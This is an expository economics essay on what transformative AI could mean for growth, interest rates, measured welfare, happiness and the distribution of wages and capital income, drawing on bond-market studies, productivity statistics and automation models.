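Investors who expect very fast growth have a reason to save less, because they will be much richer later anyway. People who expect a catastrophe also have a reason to save less, because they may not live to spend the money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that either belief should push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, since borrowers would have to offer more to attract savings. In simplified form,

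r = ρ + ηg + m

Here r is the real interest rate, g is expected growth in consumption per person, and m is the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Pure time preference, ρ, is how much people discount a benefit only because it comes later, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, η at 1 and no risk of catastrophe, trend growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A 5% yearly risk of catastrophe would raise the rate at trend growth from 3% to 8%.

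At the end of 2022, the real interest rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues took this as evidence that investors expected neither explosive growth nor catastrophe soon. But that rate is below even the 3% that the formula gives for trend growth, so the level of rates can only be a rough guide to expectations. One reason for the gap is that people save more as a precaution when the future is uncertain. This lowers rates, but the formula leaves it out.

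Bond yields also respond little to a small probability of fast growth. Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance that growth will be 2% for 15 years and then 10% for the next 15, and a 90% chance that it will stay at 2%. Applying the formula to each case and averaging the resulting bond prices gives a 30-year rate of about 3.2%, only a quarter of a percentage point above the rate with no chance of fast growth. At a 20% chance, the rate would be 3.5%. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth, but they are compatible with a substantial chance of it.

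More recent short-term rates are no higher than one would expect at trend growth. Lucia Mutikani (2026) of Reuters reported on 8 December that investors expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise its overnight rate to between 4% and 4.25% the next day. Consumer prices rose by about 3.5% over the year to the third quarter, so the real overnight rate would be under 1%. But this rate mostly reflects the central bank's efforts to control inflation, so it is a poor measure of long-run growth expectations.

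### How bond yields respond to new AI models

Changes in bond yields when AI news arrives may be more informative than the level of yields. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bonds around 30 release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, between November 2022 and December 2025. The simple theory predicts that yields would rise if good news about AI made investors expect faster growth. Instead, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

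The changes are unlikely to be due to chance. Andrews and Farboodi compared them with changes around randomly chosen dates and found many of them statistically significant. They also used forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus to separate good news about AI progress from bad. Yields fell mainly around releases after which forecasters expected general AI to arrive sooner.

The simple theory, with η at 2, implies that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (a catastrophe or an economy without scarcity) by 0.098 percentage points. Neither is very plausible as a full explanation. If the first effect lasted and added up over 30 releases, investors would have cut their forecasts of annual consumption growth by about 1.5 percentage points while watching AI improve faster than almost anyone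 had predicted.

Other theories allow yields to fall while expected growth rises. In one, the gains go mostly to shareholders, so people who buy safe bonds don't expect to become richer and may want more protection. In a model by Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Kung and Paron offer another explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. If AI raises output, tax revenue rises too and the government is more likely to repay its debts comfortably, so investors accept a lower yield.

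*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) follows up on the 2025 version of the study of model releases. Andrews and Farboodi report that it also found that yields fell around releases of models that developers keep to themselves, but that they rose around releases of models that anyone can download. This would make sense if investors expect downloadable models to spread the gains more widely, though the data don't establish that.

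Bond markets therefore seem to react to AI, but we can't tell from yields alone whether investors expect faster growth. However, Andrews and Farboodi cite a model by Wachter and Wachter in which technology companies' investment in AI makes sense only if growth expectations are high, though very uncertain.

### A bet on 15% growth

Some forecasters have staked their own money on how fast the economy will grow. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a bet, agreed in August, on whether US GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked a total of $60,000 that it will, and Ben Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't.

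The growth side wins if, in any quarter, inflation-adjusted GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Using the earlier peak means a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count as people in this calculation, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. The parties will adjust the stakes for inflation, but nobody has put money aside, so payment depends on their honour and reputation.

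At odds of four to one, the growth side gains on average if the true probability is above 20%, and the other side gains if it is below. Both sides found these odds attractive, but that doesn't mean they both put the probability at 20%. Moll presumably thinks it is much lower, since Moll and Imas call growth above 10% extremely unlikely over a longer period.

EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) gives a different account, dated November and based on a post by the economist Arnold Kling. In this version, Moll risks $80,000 against $20,000, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel joins MacAskill, and Robin Hanson is on the other side. The August terms have the same odds but don't include these stakes or name Patel or Hanson.

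To win the bet, the growth side needs something close to the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, in which GDP grows by 15.4% in the year to 2030. The median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues gave only a 10% chance of average growth above 5.5% in 2025–2029, even assuming rapid AI progress. But a five-year average of roughly 5.5% can include one very fast year, with growth of 15% in that year and about 3% in each of the other four. The bet also runs four years longer than that forecast.

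### The latest US figures

US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output outside farming and government grew quickly while hours worked stayed the same, as one would expect if AI were replacing labour. The share of output going to workers also fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

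An annualised rate shows how much productivity would grow in a year if the quarter's pace continued. The actual increase over the three months was about 1.2%. The Bureau first estimated 3.6% annualised, then raised the figure mainly because new data showed higher output. That revision raised the estimated level of output per hour by about 0.3%. If AI were adding a percentage point a year to productivity growth, it would add about 0.25% in one quarter, less than the revision.

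GDP figures are similarly unstable. Statisticians revised second-quarter growth from 1.5% to 2.2%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year* (2026), and later revised third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, according to Mutikani.

| Period | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026, annualised | 4.9% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
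| Since the end of 2019 | 2.3% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |

Over the full year, productivity grew by 2.4%, barely faster than its average since 1947. It has grown faster since 2019 than in the previous business cycle, but that period includes three years before ChatGPT. The gains are also uneven. Over the past year, productivity fell by 0.1% in manufacturing and rose by 5.0% in corporations outside finance. The corporate figure comes closest to a large acceleration, but it is preliminary and covers only part of the economy.

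The growth figures so far fit forecasts of a small effect, but they don't rule out a larger one later. An extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year, about what Acemoglu expects, would be impossible to detect even over several years. An extra 1.5 points, as Goldman Sachs forecasts, would leave productivity almost 8% higher after five years, a difference that should be clear even after the data are revised. Forecasts for the next few years can be tested sooner. The economist Gad Levanon expects GDP growth of 3% to 4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession, and Elon Musk guesses that it will exceed 3.3% in 2027.

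### How data centres raise GDP before AI does

New data centres count towards GDP as soon as companies build them, except for the imported equipment, because GDP includes only domestic production. A data centre full of imported chips therefore adds much less to US GDP than it costs.

Investment raises the growth rate only while it is increasing. Suppose US companies spend $300 billion on data centres in one year and $600 billion in the next, and half the money goes to imported equipment. The domestic part rises by $150 billion, which adds half a percentage point to growth in a $30 trillion economy. If companies spend $600 billion again in the third year, the spending adds nothing to growth. If they spend only $300 billion that year, the fall takes half a point off growth.

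EconoTimes, citing Business Today, reports that AI-related capital spending added 1.39 percentage points to US growth over the four quarters to September 2026. Output in the nonfarm business sector grew by 2.6% over the same period, so this spending may account for a large part of recent growth. The effect on GDP would be smaller if the 1.39-point figure includes imported equipment.

Finished data centres can also raise labour productivity even if technology doesn't improve, because they increase capital per worker. TFP is a better test of whether technology has improved, since it removes the effect of extra capital. The computer boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 points a year to TFP growth, according to research cited by Karger and colleagues. The economists they surveyed expect AI to add roughly half as much by 2030.

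## How far higher output makes people better off

GDP measures what an economy produces, while welfare is how well people's lives go. Economists usually connect the two with a utility function, an equation that turns a person's consumption into a number for how well off they are. Almost all utility functions have diminishing marginal utility, which means each extra dollar does a person less good than the one before. An extra $1,000 can keep a poor family housed for a month, but a millionaire would hardly notice it. A rich society should therefore gain less from further growth than a poor one, but how much less depends on how quickly marginal utility falls.

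### Two utility curves

Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's level. Two standard choices are

u = ln c and u = 1 − 1/c

Both curves equal zero at today's level of consumption, and the next dollar adds the same amount to each. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds about 0.69, however rich people already are. Under the second curve, the first doubling adds 0.5, the next 0.25 and the one after that 0.125, so the total never reaches 1. The table assumes that consumption grows as fast as output.

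| Yearly growth | Consumption after 25 years | Gain if u = ln c | Gain if u = 1 − 1/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.64 times | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 5% | 3.39 times | 1.22 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 10.8 times | 2.38 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 706 times | 6.56 | 0.999 |

Raising growth from 2% to 10% makes the gain almost five times as large under logarithmic utility, but only 2.3 times as large under the second curve. Raising it further to 30% nearly triples the gain under logarithmic utility, but increases it by only a tenth under the second curve. So the choice of curve largely determines whether explosive growth would be much better than fast growth. It also affects how much risk would be worth taking to achieve explosive growth, which a later section covers.

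### Longer lives and new goods

A person can also benefit from growth by living longer. Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), multiply utility per year by the number of years a person lives. Their utility function is

u = b + c^(1−η) / (1−η)

Here b is the base value of being alive, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses value, as in the interest-rate formula in the previous section. Setting η to 2 and b to 1 gives the second curve above. But when b is 1, life at today's consumption is worth no more than death, which is absurd once length of life matters.

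Suppose instead that b is 5, so a year of life today is worth four times what a person consumes in a year. Utility per year is then 4 today and can never exceed 5. Unlimited consumption would raise lifetime utility by a quarter, the same gain as living to 100 instead of 80. After 25 years of 10% growth, a year of life would be worth 53 times yearly consumption.

Hall and Jones use this reasoning to explain why the share of US resources spent on health rose from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000. A rich person gains little from a third car but a lot from another year in which to enjoy everything else. In their model, the best share to spend on health is typically above 30% by the middle of this century. This all depends on health spending being able to lengthen life. If nobody could live past 100 however much was spent, utility would again have a ceiling. US life expectancy rose by about 1.7 years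 per decade between 1950 and 2000, half as fast as in the first half of the 20th century.

New goods can also raise welfare beyond the limit people would reach by consuming more of the existing ones. Trammell, in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, imagines a society whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would find that utility levels off as people acquire more horses, and might conclude that further growth would add little to welfare. But a middle-class American today seems better off than anyone could be with any number of horses and nothing else.

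In Trammell's model, people spread their consumption over N kinds of goods that can't easily replace one another. With the second curve for each kind,

u = N × (1 − N/c)

With N kinds of goods, the ceiling on utility is N instead of 1. When consumption is 10.8 times today's level, utility is 0.91 with one kind of good, 1.63 with two and 2.17 with three. The last figure is close to the one for logarithmic utility. A loaf twice the usual size doesn't raise N, because people could already buy two loaves.

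N is hard to observe, but Trammell suggests estimating its growth from a puzzle in finance. People avoid risk as if extra consumption lost value quickly, yet they save for a richer future as if it lost value slowly. If the range of goods grows at rate n, the interest-rate formula becomes

r = ρ + η(g − n)

With an interest rate of 3%, pure time preference of 1% and consumption growth of 2%, the usual formula, which sets n to 0, gives an η of 1, which is logarithmic utility. If people's attitude to risk implies an η of 2, n must be 1% a year for the equation to hold.

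Trammell acknowledges that there are other possible explanations for the same puzzle. People may save because they expect to develop expensive habits, or because they expect their neighbours to get richer too. In those cases money keeps its value to each saver, but society gains much less from growth. The financial data alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The distinction matters for AI because the mechanisms in earlier sections would produce different kinds of growth. Robots that build more robots and factories with 2017 methods, as in Binder's calculation, would mostly make more of the goods that already exist, while automated research could produce new ones. If the second curve is roughly right, growth in existing goods would soon stop making people much better off, even at 30% a year.

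### What GDP leaves out

GDP counts goods at the price people pay, so a free chatbot adds almost nothing to it directly. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated the value of such tools by asking each of about 2,000 US users in March 2026 whether they would give them all up for a month in return for one randomly chosen amount between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted each amount, they calculated that the average user would want $124.50 to go without the tools for a month. Multiplying by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year. Worldwide consumer revenue from these tools was only about $14 billion in 2025.

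That average depends on a small group. Half of users would give up AI for a month for about $11 or less, but about 12% refused even $500, and they account for nearly half of the average. The true average could be higher, because the calculation caps each person's value at $500. It could also be lower, because the question was hypothetical and people may have refused offers they would accept if the money were real.

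According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, the total value people get from generative AI rose from $116 billion in July 2025 to $183 billion in July 2026. The increase equals about 0.2% of US GDP, so counting all of it as output would add only about 0.2 percentage points to measured growth. GDP is therefore not missing a large rise in living standards from free AI services.

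AI also saves time on unpaid work at home, which GDP doesn't count, so Korinek and colleagues leave it out of their scenarios. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) studied the web browsing of more than 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024. Households that had spent more time in 2021 on sites that do things ChatGPT can do were more likely to start using ChatGPT later. The economists used this difference to separate the effect of ChatGPT from the habits of the people who chose to use it.

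Blank and colleagues found that adopting ChatGPT raised leisure's share of browsing time by about 30 percentage points, while time spent on productive tasks such as study and job search stayed the same. From this they inferred that those tasks became 76% to 176% more efficient. The range is probably less certain than it looks, because they saw how long people spent but not what they got done, and had no data from phones. A large difference in earlier browsing (one standard deviation) also raised adoption by only 2.5 percentage points, so their method multiplies small differences between households by about 40, along with any errors.

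GDP can also rise when people are no better off. Accidents, pollution and natural disasters destroy things of value, but spending on repairs and clean-up counts as output, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab points out. If AI made cyberattacks cheaper and governments spent more on defence against them, GDP would rise even if people were no safer. GDP also includes investment, so an economy that puts half its output into new machines leaves only the other half for people to consume for now.

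### Putting leisure and long life on one scale

In *Beyond GDP?* (2010), Charles Jones and the economist Peter Klenow combine several of the missing items in a single number. They imagine someone who will live as a random person in a given country, without knowing whether they will be rich or poor or how long they will live. Their measure, consumption-equivalent welfare (λ), is the fraction of US consumption that would make a random life in the United States as good as a random life in that country.

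With logarithmic utility and some simplifying assumptions, the comparison between France (F) and the United States (US) is

ln λ = u_F × (e_F − e_US)/e_US + ln(c_F/c_US) + (v_F − v_US) + ½(V_US − V_F)

The first term is the difference in life expectancy, e, multiplied by u_F, the utility of a year of life in France. The other terms compare average consumption, c; the value of leisure, v; and inequality, measured by V, the variance of the logarithm of consumption. Inequality lowers welfare because a dollar is worth less to the rich than to the poor. The figures are mostly for 2005.

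| | France | United States |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person (US = 100) | 67 | 100 |
| Consumption per person (US = 100) | 60 | 100 |
| Life expectancy | 80 years | 77 years |
| Hours worked per person each year | 535 | 877 |
| Inequality (standard deviation of log consumption) | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Consumption-equivalent welfare (US = 100) | 92 | 100 |

France's GDP per person is a third lower than that of the United States, but Jones and Klenow estimate that its welfare is only 8% lower. Longer lives, more leisure and lower inequality each narrow the gap by roughly 10 percentage points. GDP per person is still a good rough guide to welfare, since the two have a correlation of 0.98 across countries, but they typically differ by about 35% in the 13 countries that Jones and Klenow studied in detail.

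In their data, welfare also grew faster than income between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, at 3.1% a year compared with 2.1%. Rising life expectancy explains most of the difference. There is no evidence that this gap would widen in proportion if output grew by 10% a year.

The measure has gaps that matter for an economy transformed by AI. It leaves out the natural environment, public safety and political freedom. In its basic form, it counts every hour away from paid work as leisure or housework, so people who lost their jobs to machines would seem to gain free time. Jones and Klenow (2016) note in an appendix that the measure assumes fixed leisure and death rates at each age, which makes it a poor guide to periods of rapid change.

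### Income and reported happiness

Researchers can ask people how they feel instead of assuming a utility curve. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin noticed that richer people were happier than poorer people at any given time, but that average happiness in the United States had not clearly risen as the country grew richer. This became known as the Easterlin paradox. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* describes the two usual explanations, that people judge their income against other people's and that they get used to what they have.

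A simple equation shows how comparison could produce the paradox. Suppose that

happiness = A × ln(own income) + B × ln(own income / average income)

If one person earns more than another in the same country and year, both their income and their relative income are higher. The slope between income and happiness is therefore A + B, where A is the effect of income itself and B is the effect of relative income. If everyone's income doubles, relative incomes stay the same and only A matters. Easterlin's finding implies that A is close to zero.

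Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed this in 2008 with larger datasets. They found that life satisfaction rose with the logarithm of income between people, between countries and over time, and that it did not level off in rich countries. Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor replied with data on ten European countries from the early 1980s to 2018, which showed no statistically significant relation between long-run growth and changes in happiness. Generous welfare states explained the changes better.

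More recent data mostly favour Stevenson and Wolfers. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling (*Economic development and emotional well-being*, 2026) used surveys of about 178,000 people in 33 European countries between 2006 and 2023. On a 0–10 scale, a country with twice the GDP per person scored 0.93 points higher on life satisfaction and 0.61 higher on an index of how often people felt happy or sad in the past week. The slopes were similar within countries as their GDP changed, which suggests that A is well above zero. But in some rich countries, including Denmark, Norway and Britain, happiness and GDP did not rise together.

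In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that individuals' daily happiness stopped rising with income somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000. In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, Killingsworth (2021) found no such limit when people reported their feelings during the day on a continuous scale. Kahneman and Deaton had used yes-or-no questions about the day before, which can't register further improvement once someone answers yes.

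The two sides then reanalysed the data together. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) concluded that happiness levels off only among the least happy 20% of people, at about $100,000. Among the happiest people, it rises faster above that income, according to a summary by Knowledge at Wharton. Even the levelling off is doubtful, because the $100,000 threshold came from the older study and the analysis allowed happiness to jump at that point, as Arslan (2024) notes in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*. When Arslan let the data determine the shape, a straight line fitted about as well.

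There is less evidence on the very rich. Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) reports that wealthy people are substantially happier than others. But *The Happiness of Millionaires*, by Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, found that among millionaires, greater wealth was associated with only modestly greater happiness, and only above $8 million to $10 million.

Overall, the survey results seem to fit the logarithmic curve better than the one with a ceiling. This evidence is inconclusive because nobody knows whether a step from 6 to 7 on a happiness scale is the same improvement as a step from 8 to 9.

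### From small differences to tenfold growth

In the European results, the slope between countries is 1.35 points of life satisfaction for each unit of log GDP. If that slope held, 25 years of 2% growth would raise life satisfaction by about 0.7 points, which is believable. But 25 years of 10% growth, which would multiply GDP about tenfold, would raise it by 3.2 points, taking a country that already averaged 7 out of 10 past the top of the scale. The relation must therefore weaken somewhere, or people must change what they mean by a 7. Fors Connolly and colleagues found some sign of weakening within countries, where gains in daily feelings shrank as GDP rose further above its usual level.

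Individual incomes vary much more. In Killingsworth's data they run from about $15,000 to $625,000, a 42-fold range. But someone who earns ten times the average also has higher status, can choose a better neighbourhood and can outbid others for scarce things. Nobody would gain those advantages if everyone became ten times richer. Studies of lottery winners are better at showing cause and effect, but winners also become richer relative to their neighbours. Comparisons between individuals therefore probably exaggerate how much better off growth would make people.

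Happiness surveys could also understate how much higher output benefits people. People in the same country and year can buy largely the same goods, so a survey can't measure the value of things nobody has invented yet. The richest person in 1900 could not buy antibiotics. If AI led to cures for common diseases, today's surveys would be a poor guide to how much better off people would be.

Comparisons between countries avoid the problem of status, at least if people judge themselves against their compatriots. But rich countries also have courts, hospitals and welfare systems that they built over generations. When Fors Connolly and colleagues allowed for how much people trust one another, the relation between GDP and well-being weakened, especially between countries. An economy could grow tenfold in 25 years without its people trusting each other more.

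China comes closest to a test of such rapid growth, and one study in the review by Fors Connolly and colleagues found that happiness there rose as the economy grew. But China started poor, when extra income could buy food, heating and basic medicine, so it is weak evidence about countries that are already rich. It seems fairly clear that higher output makes people in rich countries better off, but it is unclear by how much.

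### Growth and tolerance

Growth might also improve how people treat each other. The economist Benjamin Friedman argues in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that rising living standards make societies more tolerant, fairer and more committed to democracy. In his account, people judge their lives against their own past and their neighbours' lives. When most people live better than they used to, they worry less about their rank and feel less threatened when immigrants or minorities advance. When incomes stagnate, the comparison with neighbours matters more, and people defend what they have. Friedman supports this with the history of the United States, Britain, France and Germany, including how racial segregation hardened in the American South after the farm crises of the late nineteenth century.

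The argument depends on incomes rising, so a country that is rich but stagnant would lose the benefit. If AI raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, the extra tolerance should fade once growth returns to its old rate. By the same reasoning, an end to today's 2% growth could do political harm, which gives people in rich countries a reason to want growth even if they have little use for more goods.

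History also provides counterexamples. Friedman himself treats the 1930s as an exception, because the worst depression in American history led to the New Deal, which extended help and rights to many poorer people. Congress passed severe limits on immigration in 1924, during a decade of strong growth. China has grown faster than almost any other country without becoming a democracy. Openness and fair courts may also cause growth, and a handful of national histories is too little evidence to separate that effect from the effect of growth on openness.

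Even if Friedman is right about the past, his mechanism works only when most people can see their own lives improving. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, GDP rises sharply while wages in cognitive occupations, which employ most workers today, fall below what they would have been without AI. Such growth could make many people more anxious about their rank and less generous towards others.

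## Who receives the gains

Most people live mainly on wages, so how much they gain from faster growth depends largely on how it affects their pay. Automation can raise or lower wages, and it can do both in the same economy at different times.

### Three forces on wages

When machines take over a task, the people who did it compete for the remaining work, which lowers wages. But the automated work also becomes more plentiful, so firms want more human work to go with it, which raises wages. Automation also makes capital more useful, so people invest in more of it, which makes each remaining human task even more valuable.

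Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, combine these forces in one model. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can.) Machines can do a fraction f of all tasks. Firms spread K units of capital evenly over those tasks, and L workers evenly over the rest. With the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 0.5 and TFP at 1, output is

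Y = 1 / (f²/K + (1−f)²/L)

The wage is what one more worker would add to output:

w = Y² (1−f)² / L²

The table applies these equations to one worker, first with 10 units of capital and then with 20.

| Tasks machines can do | Output, K = 10 | Wage, K = 10 | Labour share, K = 10 | Wage, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% | 3.6 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% | 6.9 |
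| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% | 7.7 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% | 3.9 |
| All | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% | 1.0 |

With 10 units of capital, wages rise almost fivefold until machines can do about 70% of tasks. Between 70% and 90%, output rises by half but wages fall by three quarters, because workers are crowding into the few tasks left. Doubling the capital stock more than doubles the wage at 80% automation. Under full automation it makes no difference, because a worker is then worth exactly as much as one unit of capital. (The equations stop applying slightly earlier, once machines can do a fraction K/(K+L) of tasks. From then on some people work alongside machines on the same tasks, and output is simply K + L.)

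### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of the future.

| Scenario | Growth of output | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | About 2% a year | Rise roughly in line with output |
| Full automation within 20 years | Eventually 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Full automation within 5 years | Eventually 18% a year, but sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
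| A burst of automation, with some tasks staying human | Fast at first, then slower | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

The collapse is severe. The model's starting values imply a wage of 1.40, which falls to 0.50 under full automation, a drop of 64%.

If some tasks always stay human, wages keep growing in the long run as long as machines take over the remaining human tasks more slowly than capital grows. With Korinek and Suh's values, capital eventually grows by 18% a year. If machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year, wages also grow by 18%, the fastest rate possible. At 15%, wages grow by only 6%, and above 18% they fall to what a machine earns and stay there. These values assume very productive capital. If capital could grow by only 5% a year, automation faster than 5% would make wages collapse. Jones and Tonetti's historical automation rate of 1.7% is well below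 that, but McCluskey's forecast implies one above 50%.

Scarce natural resources worsen the outlook for workers. When Korinek and Suh add a mineral in fixed supply that earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the first scenario, because the shortage slows investment. Reserving some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people could keep wages growing. Slowing automation could also help workers, but the economy would give up a growing fraction of its output.

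### When machines can do everything

Restrepo (2025) argues in *We Won't be Missed* that once AI can do all work, wages will depend on the cost of the computing power that could replace each worker. If that computing power costs $20 an hour, no employer will pay a person $25, but one might well pay $19. Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, expects people to keep some work that growth doesn't depend on, perhaps in hospitality or the arts. Their wages couldn't exceed the cost of computing power either, because firms would then automate the work.

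Labour's share of income then falls towards zero as computing power grows, though this could take years. Restrepo cites an estimate of 10^21 operations a second for all the world's computers. The low end of his range for a human brain is 10^15, which gives 8 × 10^24 for eight billion people. Even if AGI were available from the start and computing capacity doubled every ten months, as Nvidia's has, labour's share could stay above 5% for about 14 years.

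Wages can rise even as workers' share of income shrinks. In the version of Restrepo's model where AI also does research, wages grow with technology, while output grows with both technology and computing power. If computing power grows by 20% a year and the returns to research are one third, wages grow by 6.7% a year and output by 26.7%.

Restrepo also proves that total wages can't end up lower than before AGI if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much. This is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh because the two use different starting points. Restrepo's workers start with no machines. In the table above, wages under full automation also return to their level without automation, which is far below their peak.

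Restrepo's guarantee is too weak to protect current wages, because today's workers depend on buildings, equipment and land, and a zone without AI would have to compete with the automated economy for these resources. In a related model by Trammell and Korinek, better robots draw investment away from the equipment that people use. If capital's exponent in the production function for human work is one third, wages rise only if the technology people work with improves more than half as fast as the robots do.

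People may also prefer human work for its own sake. Trammell and Korinek point out that spending on horses and sailboats has not fallen towards zero, although cars and motorboats replaced them in most uses. They conclude that economic theory can't predict how much people will pay for old-fashioned human services.

### Whether the winners could compensate the losers

Suppose output grows from 100 to 1,000 while the labour share falls from 60% to 5%. Workers' income falls from 60 to 50, and capital owners' income rises from 40 to 950. Transferring about 1% of capital owners' income to workers would restore workers' old income, and transferring about 7% would double it.

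Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* that new technology can always make everyone better off if governments can redistribute money without cost and markets work well. If redistribution wastes too much output, it may be impossible to compensate workers fully, and they then have good reason to oppose the technology. But in the tenfold example, a tax of about 11% on capital income would restore workers' old income even if 90% of the money were lost in redistribution.

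Market failures can make everyone worse off. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of farming in the early twentieth century, when better methods made crops so cheap that farmers' incomes collapsed. Many farmers couldn't borrow to move to the cities, and they bought fewer factory goods, so urban workers suffered too. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest this as one interpretation of the Great Depression.

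They also argue that compensation can be efficient as well as fair. If people could have insured themselves before knowing whether they would be workers or innovators, the winners would now be paying the losers. No such insurance exists, partly because nobody can write a contract about a future invention. In their model, adding one machine worker lowers total human wages by exactly as much as it raises the income of existing capital. The owners did nothing to earn this windfall, so taxing it would not discourage useful activity. In practice, taxing old capital without also taxing new investment is hard, and investors who expect a windfall tax may invest less beforehand.

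The larger difficulty is political. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that increasingly rich innovators could use their influence to resist redistribution. They add that once machines are smart enough, innovators would have less reason to support public education, which helped spread the gains of the Industrial Revolution.

### What has happened to pay so far

The US labour share fell to a record low of 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026. This figure covers only business outside farming, so it isn't directly comparable with the 60% of national income used above. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation over the year, far less than output per hour. Profits per unit of output at corporations outside finance rose by 18.7%.

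However, the data don't show that AI caused the gap between pay and productivity. Economists quoted in Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) attribute the productivity gains to investment in equipment and research, and to workers staying longer in their jobs. They blame inflation for weak pay growth.

If AI is displacing workers, it may first affect people looking for their first job, since firms can stop hiring more easily than they can dismiss staff. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no discernible drop in total employment. But a Statistics Canada study,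 which Head Topics reported in November, found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must explain at least part of the decline there. These studies suggest that AI may be making it harder for some young people to start a career, but they show no general loss of jobs.

### The dispute over taxing capital

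If most income eventually goes to capital, most of the gains will go to the people who own it. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42% owned no shares in 2022. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which would gain little from automation.

The economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth becomes ever more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when there were soon too few workers to use the extra capital, so returns fell and wages rose. Full automation would remove this limit on inequality, because capital would no longer need workers. They conclude that a progressive worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

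*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026) disputes both the forecast and the remedy. Labour's share can reach zero while work keeps some value only if capital grows without limit, and capital can keep growing only if its returns always cover depreciation and what savers require. Fast progress makes this harder because it quickly makes old machines obsolete. If AI hardware lost 30% of its value a year and savers wanted a 3% return, each new machine would have to return at least 33% a year, however many already existed. Albrecht thinks capital's share could instead settle at 70% or 80%. In the tenfold example, a labour share of 20% would more than triple workers' income.

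He objects that savers can respond to the tax by saving less. Suppose they require a return of 4% after tax, capital's exponent in the production function is one third, and 5% of capital wears out each year. With a 50% tax on capital income, capital must earn 8% before tax. In the long run, the capital stock shrinks by 42% and wages fall by 17%. Even if the government gave workers all the revenue, they would be about 4% worse off than without the tax. A worldwide tax would not solve this problem, because people everywhere could still save less.

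The objection is strong while production still requires both people and machines. It is much weaker after full automation, when wages no longer depend on the amount of capital, as the last row of the wage table shows. A tax would then slow growth without lowering wages. With Korinek and Suh's values, a 25% tax on capital income would cut long-run growth from 18% to 13% a year. Workers who owned no capital would probably still benefit from the tax for a long time, since it would give them a quarter of rapidly growing capital income. A heavy capital tax therefore makes more sense after full automation than during the transition to it.

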